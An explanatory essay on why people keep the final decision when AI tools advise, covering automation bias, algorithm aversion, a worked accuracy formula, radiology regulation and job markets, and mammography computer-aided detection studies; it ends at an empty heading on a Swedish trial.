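# Why people still make the final decision when AI gives the advice

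## What it means for an AI to advise and a person to decide

Many AI systems in hospitals, courts, electricity companies and offices produce a score, a finding or a recommendation, and a person then decides what to do. For example, software marks a suspicious area on a scan and a radiologist signs the report, or a statistical formula rates a defendant's risk of missing trial and a judge sets bail. An AI or statistical system used this way is an advisory tool. People usually call the arrangement a "human in the loop", though the phrase also covers some rather different ones.

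### From data to action

In hospital prescribing, software advises and a doctor decides. A junior doctor admitting a patient enters the patient's medicines into an electronic prescribing system. If the software finds a likely error, such as a dangerous interaction between two drugs, it displays an alert. The doctor can then remove the medicine, or dismiss the alert with a stated reason and prescribe it anyway. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with a simulated system of this kind, in which the alerts also linked to a standard drug reference so that users could check the warning.

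When software checks every order, an alert is a recommendation, and showing no alert in effect advises the doctor to go ahead. An override is a final decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Dismissing an alert is the obvious example, but a doctor who notices and strikes out a dangerous drug that the software let through has also overridden the tool, although a log of dismissed alerts would not show it. An override is corrective when the tool was wrong and the person's decision was right, as when a doctor prescribes a safe medicine despite a false alarm. A doctor who prescribes a harmful medicine despite a correct alert has also overridden the tool, but wrongly.

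This doctor is in the loop, because a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. Suppose the hospital changed the software so that it cancelled suspect orders by itself, while a pharmacist watched a screen and could restore them. The pharmacist would be on the loop, because the system acts by itself but a person can step in. If nobody watched, people would be out of the loop. People who are watching can still fail to step in. The Straits Times article *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

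People use "human in the loop" in different ways, and laws have their own definitions. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) apply the phrase to anyone involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm, including people whom others would describe as "on the loop". They also point out that whether someone is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. If a lift's task is to move between floors on request, nobody is in the loop now that lift operators have gone, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger still makes most of the decisions.

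Their definition deliberately sets no test of effectiveness, so a clerk who approves every output without reading it is still in the loop. Even a conscientious professional may have less control over the decision than it appears. Ji (2026) notes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a person can keep formal responsibility while the system redistributes the attention and confidence that go into the judgment. "In the loop" therefore describes a person's position in a process, and whether that person changes anything is a separate question.

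### Why people remain, and whether they should

People often conflate two questions: what causes organizations to keep a person in the loop, and what good that person does. Technology leaders reassure the public that there "will — and must —" always be humans in the loop, according to Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*. "Will" is a claim about what happens, which needs an explanation, while "must" is a claim about what ought to happen, which needs a justification. Russ Altman, a professor of bioengineering, makes the second kind of claim when he argues in Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022) that human control should be the default, so data on how many hospitals have automated could not refute it.

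The reason for having a person make the final decision may not match the effect that person has. A hospital might leave the decision to a doctor only because its insurer insists, and the doctor might still catch many errors. Another hospital might want a doctor to catch errors but find that she introduces more than she removes.

People who defend leaving the final decision to a person usually give one or more of five reasons. The simplest is error catching. Tools make mistakes, and a person who reviews each output can stop some of them before they do harm. The second is that the person may have information the tool lacks. For example, a physician may know that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse a blood transfusion, while a risk calculator's estimate depends on one being available. The third is accountability, the demand that somebody answer for the decision in court or before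 a professional body. The fourth is legitimacy. The people affected may accept a decision more readily from a person who can give reasons and listen to objections, and some also hold that fully automating a serious decision offends human dignity. The fifth is fallback, because someone has to be able to take over when the tool breaks down, as a pilot does if the autopilot puts the plane into a dive.

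Each of the five has some substance, but the evidence for them is uneven. For error catching, Crootof and colleagues cite MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and begin garnishing their wages without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong. After a lawsuit, the state committed itself to human involvement in every fraud determination. The comparison is only weak evidence for human review, because nobody assigned the cases to the two tracks at random, and a process that is wrong 44% of the time is a poor safeguard anyway. On legitimacy, Crootof and colleagues report a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI took part in it, but how the decision-maker had obtained the data mattered far more to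 them.

A different objection applies to accountability, because a person can fairly answer for a decision only if she had the power, information and time to make it. Otherwise, she becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a failure that others could have prevented. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that British and European law risks making the person a scapegoat, because human-in-the-loop set-ups often fail for reasons outside her control.

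What the person needs also depends on why they are there. Somebody who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Somebody who is there to explain the decision needs to understand how the tool reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. A "liability sponge", who is there to take the blame, needs only to be present. Only some of the reasons for keeping a person depend on accuracy. If the person catches no errors and has no information the tool lacks, neither error catching nor missing information justifies keeping them. Keeping them as a fallback might still be justified, because a fallback is useful in rare breakdowns that barely affect average accuracy. Accountability and legitimacy could justify keeping a person who makes the decisions somewhat worse, though anyone who gives these reasons should say how much worse is tolerable.

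A rival explanation is that people remain in the loop mainly out of habit, because professions protect their jobs, or because the rules predate the tools. Crootof and colleagues describe "warm body" roles, which exist to preserve employment, and "stand-in" roles, which exist to show that something has been done about automation, whether or not it helps. They suspect that many people in the loop today are stand-ins, but they offer no count. They also observe that professionals often present job protection as error correction. The American Medical Association, for example, prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which emphasizes assisting doctors rather than replacing them.

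A doctor may have a professional interest in keeping the final decision and also catch the AI's errors, so identifying a motive does little to show why the doctor still decides. But the explanations predict different behaviour. An organization that keeps people in the process to catch errors has reason to record their overrides, check which ones were right, and reconsider the arrangement when the tool improves, while one that keeps them there from habit has no particular reason to do so.

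### Following too readily, and not readily enough

Automation bias is the tendency to act on a tool's output, or its lack of output, when other evidence shows that the tool is wrong. To measure it in prescribing, Lyell and colleagues gave 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree nine patient scenarios, each with one unambiguous prescribing error planted in it. In some scenarios the students had no software to check their orders, in others the software's alerts were correct, and in the rest the software missed the real error and flagged a safe medicine instead.

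Without software, the students missed the planted error in 49.1% of scenarios. With correct alerts, they missed it in 8.3%. When the software failed to flag the error, they missed it in 77.8%, so they did worse with a failing tool than with none. False alarms led them to drop the safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios. The researchers had warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to check the drug reference and trust the reference if the two disagreed. Practising doctors may do better than these students did in a simulation, but the tendency also appears in practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases.

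Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, a tendency to reject a tool's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to act as admissions officers and use application data to forecast how well real business students had done. A statistical model made the same forecasts. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants, with the true result after each one. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The paper's explanation is that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver might stop trusting a GPS that picks a slow route but think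 little of picking the same route themselves.

The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst's participants had watched the tool make mistakes, case by case, whereas Lyell's students had first seen a video in which the alerts worked correctly. This may partly explain the different findings, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

### When the pair beats the tool

There are two standards for judging how well a person does with an AI tool. Augmentation means that the person with the tool does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the person with the tool does better than either the person or the tool alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%, which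 is augmentation without synergy. In classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%, which is synergy. Across many experiments, augmentation is the usual result and synergy is not. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern for generative AI.

A little arithmetic shows what separates the two outcomes. Let *a* be the share of cases that the tool gets right. Let *r* be the share of those cases that the person also decides correctly, and *w* the share decided correctly among the cases that the tool gets wrong. The accuracy of the pair is then

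a·r + (1 − a)·w.

The tool alone scores *a*. The pair beats it when a·r + (1 − a)·w > a, and subtracting a·r from both sides gives

(1 − a)·w > a·(1 − r).

A person improves on the AI tool only if she corrects its wrong recommendations more often than she turns its sound ones into wrong decisions, with both measured as a share of all cases.

A person who accepts 95% of sound recommendations and corrects half of the faulty ones has r = 0.95 and w = 0.5. The table shows her results over 1,000 cases with each of two tools, one that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 98% of the time.

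| In 1,000 cases | a = 0.90 | a = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors that she corrects | 50 | 10 |
| Sound recommendations that she spoils | 45 | 49 |
| Correct decisions, person with tool | 905 | 941 |
| Correct decisions, tool alone | 900 | 980 |

With the weaker tool she helps slightly, and the pair scores 0.905. With the better tool the pair scores 0.941, which is 39 fewer correct decisions than the tool would make alone. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the better tool leaves her fewer errors to catch and more correct advice to wrongly overrule. She neither helps nor hurts when the tool's accuracy is a = w/(w + 1 − r), which here is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.909.

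How often people override an AI doesn't show whether they are using their own judgment. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, consider an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and a person who follows it in two thirds of cases. The person's accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. Each participant in their pilot study judged twelve loan applications. If the AI is right on eight of the twelve, a person who overrides only its four wrong recommendations gets all twelve right, while one who overrides four correct recommendations and follows the wrong ones gets four right. Always agreeing with the AI doesn't show judgment either, since it gives the same accuracy as the AI alone.

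The formula can also be used to estimate how often people corrected the tool. For the pair to reach 90% on the birds with a tool that was right 73% of the time, people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors, and more if they changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. Students in the prescribing experiment corrected the software less often. They caught 22.2% of the planted errors when the software did not flag them, and 91.7% when it did. With *r* and *w* taken from those figures, students with the software would do better than students without it once it flagged more than about 41% of such errors. If the software flagged more than about 73%, blocking the drug automatically would catch more errors than the students did with its help. This calculation ignores the safe medicines that would also be blocked. Like any calculation that uses accuracy as the sole measure, it also counts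 a trivial error the same as a lethal one.

*r* and *w* also change as the tool improves. People are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. So *w* may fall as *a* rises. It may also fall because the remaining errors are in cases that people find hard too, or rise if those errors are odd enough to be obvious. Growing trust may raise *r*, and a memorable failure may lower it. In any case, a person working with an accurate tool can spoil few sound recommendations before she does more harm than good. If the tool is right 98% of the time and she corrects half of its errors, she improves on it only if she spoils fewer than about one in 98 sound recommendations. If she has grown used to its being right and corrects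 only a fifth, the limit is about one in 245.

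## Why radiologists still sign the reports

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, radiologists are in short supply. The number of active US radiologists grew by about 10% over the decade, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

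### The forecast and the job market

Other measures also suggest that radiologists are in demand. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and average pay that year was $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Medscape study that put 2025 pay higher, at $571,000, up 9% in one year. In May 2026 the recruiting platform RadBoard.io counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. A recruiter has some interest in reporting a shortage, but pay is unlikely to have risen this fast without one.

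Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and on that narrower claim he was closer to the truth. CheXNet, a model from 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and several companies now sell models that beat radiologists on benchmark tests. But he was wrong to infer from progress in image analysis that hospitals would soon need no new radiologists.

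But the job figures don't explain why radiologists still sign the reports. A hospital could employ more radiologists than ever and still let software issue the report on a normal chest X-ray. Some of the usual explanations for Hinton's error are about reading scans, while others only show why radiologists have plenty of work.

### What the software can read

Most radiology AI products perform one task on one type of image. One model detects lung nodules on a chest CT, another detects rib fractures, and another scores the calcium in the coronary arteries. Works in Progress explains that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Some platforms run many models together, but they produce a list of separate results rather than a description of the image. If a patient scanned for a suspected nodule also has a fractured vertebra, even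 a perfect nodule detector will miss the fracture, so somebody has to look at the rest of the image.

The number of AI products on the market is a poor measure of how much of radiologists' work they cover. By the end of 2025, radiology accounted for 1,094 of the 1,430 AI device authorizations on the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026). But about 60% of radiology models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans in American hospitals.

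The narrow scope of AI tools is becoming a weaker explanation for why radiologists still sign the reports. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, describes a tool that checks a single CT scan for 14 conditions. In November, Qure.ai announced that its products now cover more than 40 findings (*Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances*, 2026). Other companies are working on software that drafts the whole report. The FDA gave Aidoc's version for chest X-rays a Breakthrough Device Designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). That designation is not permission to sell the product, and the drafts are preliminary. Still, better models seem to be on the way to removing this obstacle.

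Models often lose accuracy outside the hospital that supplied their training data. Performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from elsewhere, partly because hospitals use different equipment and record their data differently. Developers often fail to test for this. Among the models from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. The training images are also easier to interpret than those in everyday practice, since developers tend to leave out scans that are blurred or have an uncertain diagnosis. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because the metal leaves bright streaks.

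A drop this large can determine whether a radiologist does better or worse than the tool. The person in the earlier worked example did worse than a tool that was right 98% of the time. If the same tool is right only 78% of the time at another hospital, she improves on it, with 851 correct decisions in 1,000 compared with its 780. A hospital that hasn't tested the tool on its own patients doesn't know which of these cases applies.

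Benchmark scores can't settle the matter either. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* reports a Stanford preprint in which general-purpose AI models did well on chest X-ray benchmarks without seeing the X-rays, and invented findings for images they hadn't been given. The result concerns general models, not the specialized products most hospitals buy, but it shows that a high score can come from something other than reading the scan.

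More varied training data could reduce the loss of accuracy, and local testing could measure it. Neither requires a radiologist to sign every report indefinitely. Somebody would still have to read enough scans to establish the right answers, and keep checking as the hospital's scanners and patients changed.

### Rules about who reads the scan

Suppose a company solved both problems. It would still find it hard to sell American hospitals a product that signs reports by itself.

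The FDA has two routes for imaging software. On the assistive route, a doctor still reads the scan and signs the report, and the manufacturer must show that its product performs as well as one already on the market. On the autonomous route, no doctor needs to read the scan, but the manufacturer must also show that the software will reject any image it can't handle, such as one that is blurred or comes from an unusual scanner. The FDA asks for more because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Few products have passed. One of them screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease.

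The higher standard is based on the assumption that a doctor who reads the scan provides some protection against the software's errors. In 2026 the FDA expressed doubts about how much. Harrison.ai had petitioned the agency to exempt several kinds of assistive radiology software from review before sale, under certain conditions. It argued in part that radiologists would readily notice if a change had made the software worse, because they look at the same images. The FDA refused on April 1. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the agency's reply that the right answer for a given patient is often unknown when the software produces its output. A doctor looking at a suspicious spot on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) may need a biopsy to find out whether the software was right.

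Over several years, the FDA had also put every application for one type of detection or diagnosis software on hold, in each case partly because of weak test methods or poor results. Many of the manufacturers already had an authorized product. So the agency doesn't treat a radiologist's review as a sufficient check on a poor tool, even though it requires less of tools whose output a radiologist reviews. These two positions are compatible if doctors catch some errors and miss others, but they offer little support for the claim that the signature is a dependable safety measure.

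Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that American patients lose out under these rules because more comprehensive tools reach other countries first. The company would benefit from looser rules, but the problem it describes could still be real. Makers of better models could get them approved through the autonomous route if they had the evidence. Updates would still be slow because a manufacturer that retrains its model generally needs a new approval, though the FDA suggested letting companies get some changes approved in advance.

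Evidence about accuracy is less likely to change payment rules. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, pays for radiology services "furnished by a physician", according to eCFR's *Conditions for payment*, part of the online code of federal regulations. It pays for an interpretation only if there is a written report for the patient's record. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, also requires a licensed physician to make the final reading. These rules don't ban hospitals from letting software read a scan, but a hospital that did so would forgo the fee, and few could afford that often. Greater accuracy wouldn't qualify the software's reading for payment, because the rules require a physician.

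Hospitals also need insurance. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of malpractice payouts in the United States, and insurers worry that one faulty program could misread many patients' scans at once. According to Works in Progress, standard contracts now often cover only readings "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician", and the insurer Berkley has a clause named "Absolute AI Exclusion". The article doesn't say which contracts require a physician's review or how many do, so it's hard to judge how common the requirement is.

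A radiologist who glances at the scan and signs would seem to satisfy a clause like that. The clause provides somebody to hold responsible, which is the accountability reason, but it doesn't ensure that she catches errors. It may also be easier to remove than the Medicare rule. The maker of the retinal screening tool promises to compensate clinics for harm from its software's mistakes if they use it as the label directs. Other companies could offer the same if they trusted their products enough, and insurers might follow once they had claims data. Few hospitals use autonomous tools now, so there is little data to collect.

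Radiologists have also defended their position. AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that the two main American radiology societies asked the FDA not to develop a route for autonomous radiology software yet. The societies had an obvious interest in the outcome. They said such software often performs poorly on varied groups of patients, and the losses of accuracy at new hospitals give that argument some support.

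### Other work and more scans

Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, supervise examinations and teach, and some carry out procedures guided by imaging. Works in Progress cites a study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012, which found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Herpfer argues that when software takes over part of a complex job, people spend more time on the other parts.

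A reader objected to the 36% figure in the comments below the article. Conversations with colleagues took only 17.8% of the time, and much of the remainder was teaching and interventional work, which many radiologists don't do. The study also counted meals. The reader suggested that a typical radiologist probably spends most of the working day on images. Interpretation took 36.4% of the recorded time, so it would make up more than half of a day without teaching, procedures and meals if those activities took more than 27.2% of the total. Interpretation and conversations together leave 45.8% for everything else, so the objection holds if about three fifths of that went on the excluded activities. That is plausible, so the 36% figure shouldn't carry much weight.

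A radiologist's other duties, such as comforting patients and placing catheters, are no reason for her to sign the report on a scan that software has read correctly. Better models won't take over those duties, so a radiologist who spends a third of her day on images could hand that third to software and keep her job.

Growing demand is another common explanation. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans within a year. Yet the hospitals that switched laid off no radiologists, according to Works in Progress. Reports came back faster, so doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per insured American rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

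Whether this protects jobs depends on whether the number of scans grows faster than the speed of the work. If all scans had sped up as much as Vancouver's CT scans, a 60% increase in their number would have left about a fifth less work per patient. If they had sped up only as much as plain X-rays, there would have been about a quarter more work. These estimates are rough because they compare one Canadian hospital with the whole United States. Demand has also grown for reasons unrelated to speed. Issue Number One, a publication at the City University of New York's journalism school, reports that the population is ageing and that emergency doctors order scans to save time or to protect themselves from lawsuits.

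Extra scans create work for radiologists only as long as a radiologist has to read them. If software issued the reports on normal chest X-rays by itself, a hospital could double the number of those X-rays without needing more of its radiologists' time. Demand can therefore explain the hiring since 2016 only together with the rules and the limits of the software.

For now, AI often adds to the work of reading scans. Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist who calls himself an optimist about AI, told Issue Number One that he has to make more decisions every day because he must check the AI's output as well as the scan. About 30% of US radiologists used AI routinely in 2025.

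### Katz and Brunner

Mitchell Katz, a doctor of internal medicine who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, said in 2026 that the rules were the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. At a forum on March 25, he said the system could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if it took on the regulatory challenge, as Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports. He proposed a more modest change, in which software would read mammograms and other X-rays first and radiologists would check the ones it marked as abnormal. He expected this to bring large savings and wider access to breast cancer screening.

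David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, supported Katz's plan. He said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from his network's software is wrong only about three times in 10,000. If so, a radiologist who reread 10,000 negative mammograms could find at most about three cancers. If she also recalled one healthy woman in 100, she would needlessly alarm about 100 women. The rereading might still be worthwhile, because missing a cancer is much worse than a needless recall. But radiologists are scarce, and she might find more cancers by spending those hours on abnormal scans or on women who would otherwise go unscreened. The figure strongly supports the plan if it is right, but Lubarsky gave it in a panel discussion, and it doesn't include how many healthy women the software flags. A missed cancer may also take years to be found, so the error rate depends on how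 long the hospital followed the women.

Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, answered Katz on April 12 at a radiology conference. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that his main argument was about money. The department has a $9.2 billion annual budget and expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years. Radiology labour costs less than 1% of the budget, or under $92 million. Even if the county dismissed every radiologist and got the software free, it would close less than 8% of the gap. Katz's plan would save even less, because radiologists would still read the abnormal scans.

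Brunner also said that the technology wasn't ready, because it invented findings and the infrastructure was missing, and that lawyers, legislators and lobbyists would resist any change in the rules. Rishi Seth, a radiologist at Rad AI, a company that sells software to assist radiologists, argues in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that without the radiologist, nobody would clearly be responsible for a missed diagnosis. Vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnoses, so the hospital, the provider and the vendor could each blame the others while the patient bore the harm. A hospital that wanted to follow Katz would need to settle who is responsible by contract beforehand.

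Brunner's budget figures are good evidence against the promise of major savings, at least in Los Angeles. But the software might still improve access, because a hospital with too few radiologists might use it to screen more women even if it saved no money. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, made the much stronger claim that any AI-only reading would immediately lead to injury and death. He gave Radiology Business no figures to support this, and he didn't distinguish a normal screening mammogram from a complicated CT scan.

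Katz asked his fellow executives why they shouldn't press New York State to change its regulations. That wouldn't be enough for mammograms, which also fall under federal rules. eCFR's *Quality standards* requires the physicians who interpret them to hold a licence, complete at least 60 hours of education in mammography and read 240 examinations under supervision before working alone, with some exemptions. They must then read at least 960 examinations every two years. The federal rules were still in place in July 2026, and New York doesn't appear to have changed its own since Katz spoke.

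The FDA has been considering the question but has not changed radiologists' position. In January it confirmed that it still oversees software that analyses medical images to recommend a diagnosis, and in April it refused Harrison.ai's petition. In August it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The paper suggests matching scrutiny to a device's clinical significance and autonomy, and assessing its competence somewhat as medical schools assess doctors. But National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance.

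European regulators have gone further. Blake reports that in September 2026 Vara obtained certification for software that can issue reports on normal breast-screening exams in 32 European countries without a radiologist reviewing them directly. The certificate allows clinics to use the software this way, but it doesn't show how many do.

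## What mammography trials found about the human reader

Katz wanted software to clear normal mammograms by itself. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors find abnormalities comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, because both have been tested in randomized trials. But in the main breast screening trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the software took over only part of a second radiologist's work.

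### Counting what screening finds

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, usually every 18 months to two years in Sweden and every three years in Britain. If a radiologist sees something suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for more images and sometimes a biopsy. European programmes generally use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third person or a panel settles disagreements. Clinics in the United States normally use one reader.

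In the control group of MASAI, a Swedish trial, radiologists double-read mammograms without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that these radiologists recalled about 19 of every 1,000 women, of whom about five had cancer. Nearly two more women per 1,000 had interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years. Radiologists overlook some of these on the mammogram, but others grow afterwards, so even a perfect reader couldn't prevent them all.

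Screening found 74% of the cancers in this group, a measure called sensitivity. It cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, a measure called specificity. Researchers report both because overall accuracy means little when cancer is so rare. Software that cleared every woman would be right more than 99% of the time but would find no cancers. Recalling more women usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so a gain in one is impressive only if the other stays about the same.

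In Germany, screening found only about 70% of breast cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two readers checked each mammogram, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The work is also monotonous. A radiologist in a screening programme may read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Software that never gets tired is an obvious remedy, and American clinics tried it on a large scale more than 20 years ago.

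### Computer-aided detection

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. The software marked suspicious spots on the image. Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram without the marks, then turn them on and check for anything they had missed.

Early tests were promising. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential Contribution of Computer-Aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*, ran the software on old mammograms from women later diagnosed with cancer. It marked 89 of 115 cancers that radiologists had missed and reviewers thought should have led to a recall. Freer and Ulissey (2001), in *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection*, studied 12,860 mammograms in ordinary practice. Radiologists found 41 cancers on their own and 49 after looking again with the software's marks, while the recall rate rose from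 6.5% to 7.7%.

Medicare began paying extra for computer-aided detection, and by 2008 American radiologists used it on about three quarters of the screening mammograms that Medicare covered. There was already evidence against it by then. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined about 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, the biopsy rate rose by about 20% and specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms rose from 4.15 to 4.20, but both increases could be due to chance.

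Seven clinics is a small number, and the software was an early version that worked on film. Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, repeated the comparison with more than 600,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost the same. By then, clinics had had years to get used to the software's marks.

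The design of the early tests probably misled people. Warren Burhenne's team tested the software without a radiologist, so they couldn't know whether one would believe a correct mark among many false ones. In Freer and Ulissey's study, every cancer found on the second look counted as a gain. If the radiologist had looked less carefully the first time because she knew the marks were coming, the comparison would not have shown the resulting drop in her unaided performance.

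Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) looked for that loss in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*. They had 20 readers judge 60 cases, half of them with cancer, using the software's output, and another 19 judge the same cases without it. They deliberately included many cancers that the software had got wrong. The readers with the software found fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark. These readers apparently took the absence of a mark to mean that nothing was there, much as Lyell's medical students did when the prescribing software showed no alert. Cancer is far rarer in a real clinic, and the software failed less often there, so the experiment doesn't show how many cancers radiologists missed this way in practice.

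### Wrong advice followed and good advice ignored

Computer-aided detection relied on features that engineers largely designed by hand. The deep-learning systems that replaced it learn from large collections of images and are much more accurate. But radiologists still have to decide when to believe the software, and two experiments from 2023 suggest that they can both accept its mistakes and reject its correct advice.

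Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

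| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two columns correspond to *r* and *w* in the earlier formula. The suggestions were right in 28 of 40 cases, or 70%. With that software, the very experienced radiologists would score about 71%, barely better than the software alone, and the inexperienced ones about 62%. If the software were right 90% of the time and the radiologists behaved the same way, even the very experienced group would score only 79%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the danger, because neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart and a mismatch isn't always a medical mistake. Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so we can't tell from their figures how the same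 radiologists would have done with no suggestions.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found the opposite problem with chest X-rays. They asked 180 radiologists to estimate how likely patients were to have various conditions, and varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the image but was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses got better when the AI's predictions were confident and worse when they were uncertain.

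The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same image. If a shadow looks like pneumonia to the radiologist, it may well look like pneumonia to the AI for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to both.

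The clinical history did improve the diagnoses. This is good evidence for keeping a person who has information the AI lacks, at least when the AI sees only the image. The case is weaker if a developer can give the software the same history.

The two experiments don't conflict. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and received a single category each time, while Agarwal's received probabilities to combine with their own. In the formula's terms, the main problem was a low *w* in the first case and a low *r* in the second. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined data on 140 radiologists in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would benefit from it, and wrong predictions made radiologists' performance worse. So a hospital can't assume that senior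 radiologists will use the software safely, even though the most experienced ones resisted wrong suggestions best in Dratsch's experiment.

Using AI may also weaken doctors' own skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists who began using AI routinely in colonoscopies. Before the change, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterward, they found one in 22.4% of those they performed without AI. The study is only suggestive, because the patients before and after differed in ways that affect this rate, and other measures of performance didn't clearly decline. If mammogram readers lost skill in the same way, they would be less useful as a fallback.

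### The Swedish trial

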